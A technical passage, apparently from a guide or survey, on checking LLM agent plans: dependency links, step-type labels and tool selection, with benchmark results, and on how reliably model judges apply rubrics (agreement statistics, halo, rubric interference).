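Sometimes a plan fails because of something outside it. Zhao gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in order. Comparing the plan's steps would not reveal this problem, because none of them changed the price. The planner could add a step that reads the price again just before confirming. The price could still change after that check, but there would be less time for it to do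 so.

### How well models get links right

TaskBench was an early attempt to score a plan's links separately from its steps. Shen and colleagues gave models a request and a set of tools, and compared the plans with reference graphs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it found. These are GPT-4's results, out of 100:

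| Set of tools | Tools | Links | Links in simple chains | Links in branching plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models from Hugging Face | 81.5 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Multimedia tools | 90.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.6 |
| Daily-life services | 96.9 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 42.0 |

A link counts as right only if both tools it joins are right, so a wrong tool makes its links wrong too. This explains only part of the gap between the tool and link scores. If 96.9% of the tools were right and mistakes fell independently, both ends of a link would be right about 94% of the time, well above 80.5. The difficulty is clearest with the daily-life services, where any tool may follow any other, so the links can't be inferred from input and output types. GPT-4 did well when the plan was a chain but poorly when it branched, although it still chose nearly all the right tools.

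Qiao and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024. GPT-4 scored 67.3 for putting steps in a valid order but 52.5 for the whole graph. Their graph score is based on the largest part of the plan whose steps and links both match the reference, so missing or unnecessary links lower it. Researchers still score steps and links separately, as in *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026).

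*MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, also tests whether the links carry the right data. It contains 100 working projects built from public automation templates, with an average of 9.1 tools each. In one test, models received the steps in shuffled order without their links and had to restore the links. In another, they received the first half of a workflow and had to write the rest, together with a program to run it. The table shows five of the 11 models.

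| Model | True links recovered from shuffled steps | Link F1 when extending | Correct data references when extending | Extended workflows that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 74.3 | 41.8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 73.5 | 37.5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 71.1 | 41.6% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9% | 70.5 | 36.2% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 68.4 | 39.0% | 6% |

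The models were much better at restoring the order of given steps than at connecting new ones. However, the scoring in the first column is lenient, because it counts only the true links that a model recovered and does not penalise extra ones. The models scored far lower on data references than on links, with none above 42%. This scoring is strict, because it compares references position by position, so one additional step can make later references count as wrong even if they point to the right result. The true share of correct references is probably higher, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models often get the data wrong even when they get the order right.

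Link scores were also a poor guide to whether a workflow would run. Of the 11 models, GPT-4o-mini had the third-best score for data references but the lowest rate of successful runs. Many failures were unrelated to the plan. Among the 743 failed runs with usable error records, 24.8% stopped on syntax or import errors in the generated code. The largest group, 31.9%, failed on calls whose arguments broke the tool's declared format. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which two tools each worked alone, but the workflow passed one tool's output to the other in a form it could not accept. A checker that compares data types could catch such a fault before execution. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

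Models can do well when a task states every input and output. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, generated 2,296 easy problems in which an action may run only after all its declared inputs are known. Of the plans that the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote for the solvable problems, 91% could be executed, 85% reached the goal and 69% reached it in the fewest possible actions. None of these problems needed more than eight actions, so the figures may not hold for longer plans.

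In the customer-call plans of Nathan and colleagues, dependencies scored highest of the seven dimensions. The 14 models averaged 92.8% of the available points when their prompts did not include earlier revisions of example plans, and the judge agreed well with people on this dimension when it had a reference plan. But one faulty step lowers a long plan's score by only a few points. If the average means that about 7% of steps have wrong dependencies, and the faults are independent, only 47% of ten-step plans would have every dependency right. For the best model, which scored 97.9%, the share would be 81%. Faults probably cluster in the harder plans, which would raise both shares, but many plans could still have at least one wrong dependency.

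In all of these results, models wrote the links themselves, whereas a judge has to decide whether a given link should exist. Lal and colleagues tested a very similar task by asking models whether one step of a cooking recipe must happen before or after another. Half of the 2,840 questions were about steps that could go in either order. GPT-4o recognised 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones, evidently because it treated almost any earlier step as a requirement. When it was asked to explain each answer after giving it, it recognised 57% of the independent pairs and 86% of the dependent ones. The best model overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro with explanations, reached an average F1 of 0.73, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

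If newer judges share this bias, they will report most missing links but also many needless ones. This works fairly well for the supplier plan. The judge would probably report that step 4 needs step 3, and adding that link prevents a wrong email. It might also report that step 3 needs step 2, and adding that link delays the email by six seconds. The bias is more harmful in plans with many parallel steps. A planner that adds every link the judge reports should run the cycle test again afterwards.

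Language models can improve at writing plans without improving as much at checking them. In *StepBench* (2026), the score for complete plans rose from 11.2% for the smallest Qwen3 model tested (4 billion parameters) to 73.8% for the largest (32 billion). Accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 48.6% in putting steps in order and from 49.7% to 57.3% in detecting an incorrect step. The tasks use different measures, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the size of the gains suggests that developers should test a model's checking separately.

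When the planner repairs a link, it also has to avoid damaging the rest of the graph. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a tool that lets a user select some steps and ask the planner to rewrite only those. The planner receives the selected steps and a specification of their inputs and outputs, but not the full plan. This protects the other steps from accidental changes. However, if a user selected only step 4 of the supplier plan, and the specification listed the late rates as its sole input, nothing in the planner's input would show that step 3 produces the complaints. The user would have to select both steps to repair the missing link.

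## Checking step types

Even if every dependency is right, a step fails when it goes to the wrong worker. Besides the worker, a step's type usually determines which inputs the step needs, which checks apply and whether a person must approve it. For the supplier plan, a developer might define the five types like this:

| Type | Inputs | Output | Check before running | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
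| QUERY | Table, columns and filters | Rows | The columns exist | No |
| SEARCH | A question and a set of documents | Passages | The agent may read the documents | No |
| COMPUTE | Numbers and a formula | Numbers | Every number has a source | No |
| WRITE | Facts and instructions | Text | Every fact has a source | No |
| SEND | Text and addresses | A sent email | The addresses are valid | Yes |

A wrong label can therefore skip a check or an approval as well as choose the wrong worker.

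### Label sets in use

Nathan and colleagues' contact-centre planner has three step types. T2S turns an instruction into a database query and suits counts and trends. RAG searches call transcripts and suits questions about what people said. LLM combines or reformats earlier results. The tool descriptions also list what each tool can't do. For example, the database typically stores one sentiment for a whole call, so a step that looks for calls where an unhappy customer became happy has to use RAG, even though "sentiment" is a database field.

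*Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes stories and reports by repeatedly splitting the task into subtasks. The system distinguishes three types of subtask by what they change. Retrieval brings outside information into the agent's memory, reasoning derives new information from what is already there, and composition changes the text. For reports, each type goes to a different agent. When the researchers removed the types from the story-writing version, its overall score in pairwise comparisons fell from 2.14 to 0.72 with GPT-4o and from 2.85 to 0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The types also guided how the system split each task, so better routing may explain only part of the difference.

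Types can also describe risk. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has four optional yes-or-no labels:

| Label | Question | Assumed if missing | What the agent's software might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | If yes, show a warning |
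| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | If yes, examine the output for untrusted content |

The protocol's maintainers test any proposed label by asking what the software would do differently because of it, and this is a good test for step types too. QUERY and SEARCH need separate labels because they go to different workers, but "write a summary" and "write a comparison" could share one.

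The risk labels can miss actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Sending one adds a message and destroys nothing, so a developer could reasonably answer "no" to destructiveHint. Software that warns only about destructive tools would then send the email without asking.

### Three checks

A rubric can ask three separate questions about a type:

- **List check:** is the label one of the allowed types? A checker can settle this by looking it up.
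- **Form check:** do the step's inputs and outputs match the form declared for its type? A checker can settle this if the planner and the developer have declared both.
- **Meaning check:** does the type suit the work that the step describes? This requires judgment.

Step 3 of the supplier plan, which looks for customers' main complaints with a QUERY, passes the list check. It also passes the form check if a QUERY only has to take text and return text. If a QUERY has to name a table and columns, as in the definitions above, the planner must name a column that holds complaints, and a checker with the list of columns will find that it doesn't exist. The step fails the meaning check in either case, because the complaints are in emails. To recognise this, the judge needs information about what the database and the email archive contain.

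Form checks can find faults that look harmless in prose. In one example from Nathan and colleagues, an early draft passed RAG's output directly to T2S. RAG returns text and a table, but T2S needs a list of call identifiers, so the next revision added an LLM step to extract them. A program could also enforce Xiong and colleagues' rules about the order of task types. A series of retrieval tasks must lead to a reasoning task that summarises the results, and a composition task must end with a composition subtask.

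Declared input formats are common in practice. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 tool servers that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol. The 195 servers that started successfully offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious error in its declared input format.

However, a tool can fit the available inputs and still be the wrong choice. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested four models on 102 tasks with 100 invented tools, each with a contract that listed its required inputs and its outputs. One filter showed the models only the tools whose inputs were available, about six at a time. The models still made almost two wrong choices per task and completed 65% of the tasks. A second filter used the contracts to find the shortest path to the goal and showed only the next tool on that path. Wrong choices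 fell to 0.01 per task and success rose to 99%. Much of that improvement came from the setup, because the contracts were accurate and the models had only one tool to choose from. The first filter's poor result is more informative for a form check. An agent asked to move an appointment may have all the inputs it needs to create a new one, but creating it would leave the old appointment in place.

### Why labels go wrong

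In Nathan and colleagues' study, matching tools to instructions was the weakest of the seven dimensions when the prompts did not include earlier revisions of example plans. The 14 models averaged 69.1% of the available points for it, compared with 92.8% for dependencies.

One cause is that types overlap. A question about why customers complain could go to the database, which stores a category for each call, or to the transcripts, which contain the customers' own words. Nathan and colleagues mark such steps with a separate tag, so that the planner considers using both tools. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) includes a test of tool choice, and removes any supposedly wrong option that could run in the current state and achieve the goal, because the test would otherwise count a good choice as an error. A judge can make the same mistake if the rubric asks which type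 is best, so it is better to ask whether the chosen type can do what the step requires.

Some steps contain two jobs. In the first draft of Nathan and colleagues' example plan, the database was assigned both to find unresolved calls and to detect a change of sentiment within each call. It could do only the first, so the final plan used RAG for the second. Xiong and colleagues assume that a planner can always give each subtask exactly one type, and they classify a mixed task by its main purpose. This works well for a writing step that includes a little fact-checking, but it would be dangerous for a step like "Write the comparison and email it to the managers", whose main purpose may be writing even though sending is the irreversible part. A planner should split that step, or at least label it SEND.

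A fixed list can also lack a type that a task needs. If the supplier task required a phone call, a planner limited to the five types might choose SEND, and the plan would pass the list check. A developer could add a type such as UNSUPPORTED that stops the plan and triggers a request for help, but a model has to recognise when to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, declined only 16% of the tasks from which Sun and colleagues had removed a required tool.

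### Tools that look alike

Similar names and descriptions cause errors even when the right tool is available. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that lists wrong tool selection among the most common failures, especially when names are similar. In Afsar's sample, 2.8% of the tools had a description very close to another tool's, and in every case both tools came from the same server. These tools belonged to groups whose names paired the same noun with different verbs, such as "list", "get" and "create", so a plan with one wrong word in a tool name can create a record instead of reading one.

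Sun and colleagues tested this kind of confusion by adding two, four, six, eight or ten similar but irrelevant tools to 300 of their benchmark's planning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct plans with and without the extra tools for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Whole plan, original tools | Whole plan, extra tools | Next actions, original tools | Next actions, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
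| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 55.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 69.9 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 21.4 | 73.3 | 69.6 |

Whole-plan correctness fell by 22.0 points for GPT-5 (calculated before rounding) and by 12.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Predictions of the next one to three actions worsened much less. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the many choices a whole plan requires at once, where one wrong tool can spoil the later steps. If a planner avoided the irrelevant tools 97% of the time at each step, it would avoid them throughout 94% of two-step plans but only 74% of ten-step plans.

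Misunderstanding tools seems to explain more of GPT-5's decline than of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With extra tools, 15.8% of GPT-5's answers were wrong about what a tool does, compared with 2.3% of its whole plans and 8.2% of its next-action predictions on the benchmark's ordinary tasks. Claude's rate with extra tools was 6.7%, between its rates of 3.2% and 7.0% on the ordinary tasks.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted lookalike tools with six different defects to see which kinds newer models would call by mistake. The table shows how often agents called each kind, as a percentage of the tasks where it was present. It compares the average for six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, with a small open model.

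| Defect in the planted tool | Commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated description of its powers | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Too narrow, such as weather for one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Returns old, stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Outdated version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Requires an input the agent cannot supply | 0.8% | 24.5% |

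The commercial models mostly avoided tools with defects visible in the description or the list of inputs, but they often chose tools with exaggerated descriptions. Asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 ignored the ordinary conversion tool and called an "advanced" one described as research-grade. On average, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task went to planted tools, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 31.1% for GPT-4.1.

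A judge's verdict could be more useful to the planner if it named one of these categories instead of only "wrong type". The categories also show where a checker can help. A program can detect a required input that no step supplies, but neither a program nor a judge can find a login requirement that the description omits.

An agent that acts step by step can sometimes recover from calling the wrong tool. After calling a planted tool, Claude Opus 4.8 then called a correct one in 82% of cases, though there were only 11. A planner that writes all its steps in advance gets no error message, so the type check has to find the mistake.

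Making the right tool more prominent may not prevent these errors. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined 198 wrong tool choices by three small open models. In 80% of them, the model had given the correct tool the most attention, which measures how strongly its calculations draw on each part of the text. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed 18.2% of the errors, and repeating its description fixed 16.7%. Larger models may respond differently.

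### What overall accuracy hides

To find out which types a planner confuses, a developer can ask people to label a sample of steps and compare their labels with the planner's. A confusion matrix shows the result, with a row for each correct type and a column for each label the planner gave. This invented example covers 1,000 steps:

| Correct type | QUERY | SEARCH | COMPUTE | WRITE | SEND | Total |
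|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUERY | 335 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| SEARCH | 22 | 228 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| COMPUTE | 2 | 0 | 194 | 4 | 0 | 200 |
| WRITE | 0 | 0 | 3 | 176 | 1 | 180 |
| SEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The planner labelled 948 of the 1,000 steps correctly (94.8%). Of its 52 errors, 34 confuse QUERY with SEARCH, which suggests that those two types need clearer descriptions. But the planner also labelled five of the 20 SEND steps as WRITE, so those emails could go out without approval.

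Suppose a new version of the planner corrects 20 of the confusions between QUERY and SEARCH but labels ten more SEND steps as WRITE. Its accuracy rises to 95.8%, while the share of SEND steps it labels correctly falls from 75% to 25%. If an unapproved email has a weight of 100 and any other error has a weight of 1, the weighted error total rises from 547 to 1,527.

When to ask for approval also depends on how much worse an unapproved send is than an unnecessary request. Let *p* be the probability that a step sends something. If an unapproved send is 100 times as bad, running the step without approval has an expected loss of 100*p*. Asking for approval has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, since the request is wasted only if the step sends nothing. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. If the planner gives only a label and no probability, a developer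 could still require approval whenever the planner and the judge disagree about whether a step sends anything.

The harm from mislabelling a SEND step as WRITE also depends on how the executor uses the label. If the WRITE worker cannot send email, the managers receive nothing, and someone will probably notice and correct the mistake. If one worker has every tool and the label determines only whether to ask for approval, the email goes out without approval. Giving each worker only the tools its type requires makes the error much less harmful.

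*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that, in tasks with external functions, almost all of the models' mistakes were failures to use a tool they needed. A planner with this tendency might label a step WRITE when it should be QUERY, and the writing worker could then invent the missing facts.

An automatic labelling program can miss most destructive tools. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people listed 1,519 tools from public code and classed 319 as destructive. A program flagged only 54 of those 319 and missed the other 83%. It failed to find 131 of them, and found 134 but didn't flag them. Its accuracy across all the tools was therefore at most 83%, while a program that flagged nothing would have scored 79%. A separate check of 60 tools produced five disagreements about whether a tool was destructive, all over actions that the annotators judged reversible or harmless, such as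 renaming a project.

Steps with outside effects are also becoming more common. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which the share of use going to tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of the tools had no risk labels. Software that follows the protocol's cautious defaults would treat all of those as possibly destructive, even tools that only read data, and ask the user for many needless confirmations, but ignoring the defaults could let a deletion run without approval. Labels from an unknown server may also be false, so the agent's developer has to decide which tools need approval and enforce that rule outside the plan.

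## How the rubric is put to a model, and how well its verdicts match people's

After choosing the criteria, a developer has to turn them into instructions for the judge, and the form of the question affects the verdict. The table shows three ways to ask about dependencies in the original supplier plan, with a plausible answer to each.

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scale | How good are the plan's dependencies, from 1 to 5? | 4 |
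| Yes or no, whole plan | Does each step declare every step whose output it uses? | No |
| Yes or no for each step, with evidence | Which words in the step show what it uses, and which steps produce those things? Does it declare them all? | Step 4: no. It uses "the complaints" from step 3 but declares only step 2 |

The planner can learn what to fix only from the last answer. That answer also requires the most text, and a developer has to check whether the extra detail makes the verdicts more accurate.

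### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that match, but this can mislead when people give most steps the same verdict. Suppose people find a fault in 10 of 100 steps. A judge that passes every step agrees with them 90% of the time. A judge that finds six of the ten faults and wrongly flags four sound steps agrees 92% of the time, only two percentage points more, even though it catches six faults that the first judge misses.

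Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. For the other judge, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

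Other statistics answer different questions, and each has a blind spot:

| Statistic | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of reported faults that are real | Faults the judge did not report |
| Recall | The share of real faults that the judge reports | False alarms |
| Rank correlation | Whether the judge and people put plans in a similar order | A judge that scores every plan too low |
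| Krippendorff's alpha | Whether several raters, or several runs of one judge, give the same scores | Errors that all of them make |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is at chance level.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. Nathan and colleagues had two people choose the best of three answers to each of 80 questions about customer calls. The two agreed 82.5% of the time (kappa 0.69). A model judge agreed with the final human labels 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.65), so it had little room to improve on that task.

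### Yes-or-no questions and graded scales

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for judging with rubrics. The toolkit supports yes-or-no criteria, graded criteria with a description for each level, and criteria where the judge picks a category. Category criteria suit checking step types. A judge could pick a type for each step without seeing the planner's label, and a program could then compare the two.

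They tested all three forms on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, it matched the reference label 87.0% of the time. On the four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. On the one category criterion, response length, it was right 81.0% of the time but recognised only 14% of the responses that were too long.

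These figures don't prove that yes-or-no questions are more reliable. A scale with more levels allows more ways to disagree, and the criteria covered different subjects. Naturalness, a graded criterion, had a higher kappa (0.719) than factual accuracy (0.642), although the weighting for near misses makes the two hard to compare. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the question forms on this evidence.

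When a score decides whether a plan passes, a one-level error matters most if the threshold lies between the two levels. If a plan needs a 4 to pass, a judge that often gives 4 where people give 3 will accept many faulty plans, even though its scores are nearly always within one level of theirs. With a yes-or-no criterion, the developer can describe the boundary in the question itself.

Many scores in the contact-centre study by Nathan and colleagues come from yes-or-no decisions about single steps, with a deduction for each faulty step. Whether the plan would answer the question depends on the whole plan, so the judge scores this by choosing among three levels: 0 for an irrelevant plan, 0.5 for one that answers part of the question, and 1 for one that answers all of it.

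A yes-or-no question can still require difficult judgment. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports by three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth. In a rubric for plans, the question "Does each step make sense given the steps before it?" probably leaves more room for disagreement than "Does each step declare every step whose output it uses?"

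Graded examples can modestly improve a model's agreement with people on how to apply a criterion. On 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 previously correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 22.

### Evidence and "cannot assess"

Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit requires the judge to give a short explanation with every verdict and, in its standard prompt, to cite evidence. For a plan, the evidence could be a step number and a few quoted words. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in that step, which catches invented quotations, but it can't check whether they support the verdict. The model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached the verdict.

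A model can detect a fault without locating it correctly. Jia and colleagues used specialised judges to examine records of completed agent runs. The judge for tool calls detected 96.9% of the errors in its area but gave the right location for only 40.6%. A planner that is correctly told its plan has a fault, but is given the wrong step number, may rewrite a sound step and leave the faulty one unchanged.

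The toolkit also lets the judge answer "cannot assess", so a judge that lacks the necessary information doesn't have to guess. For example, the supplier rubric could include the criterion "Does the data that each step needs exist?" A judge that hasn't seen the delivery table's columns cannot know whether they include arrival dates, so it should answer "cannot assess".

The developer then decides whether the toolkit leaves the criterion out of the score, treats it as failed, gives it no credit or gives it partial credit. Leaving it out would be a poor choice for the supplier plan, because once the planner has fixed the type and the missing link, every remaining verdict would be a yes. A gate could instead fetch the column names and ask the question again.

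### Halo

Halo is the effect of a rater's overall impression on the scores for separate dimensions. A judge might score the supplier plan's dependencies too high because the plan is clearly worded. If halo is strong, six yeses from one judge may contain little more information than a single yes.

Halo is hard to measure because good work is often good in several ways at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used a standard method from educational testing, a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the dimension's difficulty. If a rater's remaining errors rise and fall together across dimensions, that suggests halo.

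Twelve model judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five dimensions, and their remaining errors had an average correlation of 0.264. Trained people who had scored two sets of English essays showed correlations between 0 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. This made the models look somewhat worse than people, but the comparison mixed different essays, languages and rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the English essays on the same dimensions as the people:

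| English essays | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

With the same essays and dimensions, no model showed more halo than the more affected person on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question open. The people's scores were the same in both analyses, but their halo estimates rose a lot once the models' scores were included, so the method is sensitive to which scores are used. Although people with a lot of halo are a low standard for comparison, the evidence gives no good reason to think that models show more halo than trained people do.

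Scoring each dimension in a separate call reduced the halo effect. Across six of the cheaper models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. These results all come from essays. Plans may show more or less halo, but a developer can run the same comparison on them at little cost.

### Rubric interference

A verdict can also change because of the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The researchers kept the work and the criterion the same, and changed the rest of the rubric in four ways:

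- **Expansion:** they compared a verdict on one criterion alone with the verdict on it in the full rubric.
- **Subsetting:** they compared a smaller set of criteria with a larger set that contained it.
- **Reordering:** they shuffled the criteria.
- **Noise:** they added criteria written for unrelated work.

In the expansion test, Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against up to ten yes-or-no criteria each. It gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated the same evaluation with different random seeds, every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time.

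Interference grew with the number of criteria. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the average difference between separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. After the researchers added irrelevant criteria, the model kept all its scores unchanged for only 20% of the answers.

Halo makes a judge's scores on separate dimensions more alike, while interference can push them apart, and the two can occur together. In one example of interference, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it scored them separately. When it scored them in a joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2, so the average stayed at 3 and would have hidden both changes.

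Separate calls prevent interference between criteria, but they don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. On the medical conversations, separate verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's slightly more often than joint verdicts did for Qwen3-32B (83.0% against 81.5%) and Qwen3-14B. Joint verdicts agreed more often for Qwen3-8B (77.3% against 72.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither method had a consistent advantage, though agreement with another model is only weak evidence of correctness. Joint verdicts may sometimes benefit from related criteria that direct the judge to something relevant.

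Separate calls also require more computation. A rubric with six criteria needs six calls that each process the plan, although a system can run them at the same time and reuse the stored processing of the shared text. As an alternative, the researchers trained a judge to make its joint verdicts resemble its separate ones. This raised the share of scientific answers with identical scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, but brought no improvement for Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations.

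A developer who stays with a joint prompt should at least keep the criteria in a fixed order and retest the whole rubric after adding a criterion. Otherwise, a new criterion about email addresses could change the verdict on dependencies without anyone noticing.

### The contact-centre planning study

The study by Nathan and colleagues compares these designs on plans. Its rubric has seven dimensions:

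- **Dependencies:** each step lists the earlier steps it needs and no others.
- **Format:** the plan follows the required structure, with correct references to earlier steps.
- **Step executability:** each step is simple enough for one tool call.
- **Query adherence:** the plan would answer the question if every step ran perfectly.
- **Redundancy:** the plan contains no repeated or unused work.
- **Fit of tool to step:** the chosen tool can do what the step says.
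- **Complete use of tools:** the plan uses both the database and the call transcripts where both hold relevant information.

Two annotators independently ranked three plans for each of 80 questions, separately on each dimension. The plans were the last three versions in a series of revisions that ended with a plan people had approved. The annotators agreed on 90.9% of the rankings (kappa = 0.82), and a senior annotator settled the rest.

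Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the same plans in four ways, using either one prompt for all seven dimensions or a separate prompt for each, with or without the approved plan as a reference. GPT-5 scored them only with separate prompts and the reference. The table shows how often each judge's ordering of the plans agreed with people's.

| Dimension | One prompt | One prompt, reference | Separate prompts | Separate prompts, reference | GPT-5, separate prompts, reference |
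|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 62.7% | 67.8% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.4% |
| Format | 39.2% | 53.9% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Step executability | 58.4% | 60.2% | 72.6% | 79.4% | 65.7% |
| Query adherence | 39.8% | 47.5% | 75.8% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Redundancy | 53.0% | 56.3% | 85.6% | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Fit of tool to step | 49.0% | 52.9% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Complete use of tools | 11.8% | 42.8% | 60.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

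Splitting the prompt helped much more than adding a reference. Without a reference, separate prompts raised the average across the seven dimensions from 45% to 78%, while adding a reference to the single prompt raised it only to 54%. Much of the gain from splitting may come from the specialised rules and examples that Nathan and colleagues wrote into each dimension's prompt. The interference study seems to give weaker support for separate calls, but it kept the instructions the same and shortened only the list of criteria.

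The measure of agreement, which Nathan and colleagues call "relaxed", is also lenient because it counts ties as agreement. If people rank plan B above plan A, the judge agrees with them as long as it scores B at least as high as A. A judge that gave every plan full marks would therefore reach 100% agreement.

Ties are especially likely for dependencies, because plans near the end of a revision sequence have few dependency faults left. In the study's worked example about refund calls, the first draft and the final plan both scored 10 out of 10 for dependencies. The 96.0% and 97.3% figures are therefore probably inflated. Nathan and colleagues don't give the number of ties, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

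The dependency figures are still somewhat informative. The single prompt reached only 62.7% on the same plans, so it must often have scored a worse plan above a better one, which the separate prompt rarely did. But a judge can avoid that mistake without finding any missing links.

On complete use of tools, the judge must have preferred the plans that people ranked lower. Ties cannot explain the 11.8%, since guessing without ties would put about half the pairs in the right order. Possibly, plans that make full use of the tools sometimes send both the same question, which the judge may count as wasted work because it scores redundancy in the same call.

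Nathan and colleagues used these 80 questions both to tune the judges' prompts and to test them, though they describe the set as held out. Prompts tuned on a set of plans usually do better on those plans than on new ones, so all the figures for separate prompts may be too high.

The effect of a reference plan depends on the rubric question. The printed prompt for dependencies shows the judge only the plan, which fits the small difference between 96.0% and 97.3%. Under the prompt for complete use of tools, the judge has to check whether the reference plan puts one question to two tools, then look for the same pair in the plan it is judging. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the model compares two plans, not whether it can recognise by itself that a question needs both tools.

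A gate normally has no reference plan, so the column for separate prompts without one is the best guide to its performance. In that column, the judge agreed with people on 65.4% of the comparisons about tools and 75.8% of those about whether the plan would answer the question. The tool figure is not far above chance, and ties may have raised it.

The same study contains a stricter test, in which ties play no part. GPT-4o examined 400 single steps without a reference plan and marked each as sound or as having a particular fault. People had done the same. The counts give the two kinds of error directly:

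| | GPT-4o found a fault | GPT-4o found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| People found a fault | 315 | 19 |
| People found no fault | 15 | 51 |

GPT-4o passed only 5.7% of the faulty steps but objected to 22.7% of the sound ones. It also gave the "incorrect tool" label to 55 of the 66 steps that people had labelled that way. The results for tool choice are better than the ranking test suggests, perhaps because a definite mismatch is easier to recognise than a small difference between two nearly finished plans. However, these steps also came from the tuning questions, and five in six were faulty. In a set of mostly sound plans, a large share of the judge's objections would be false at the same error rates.

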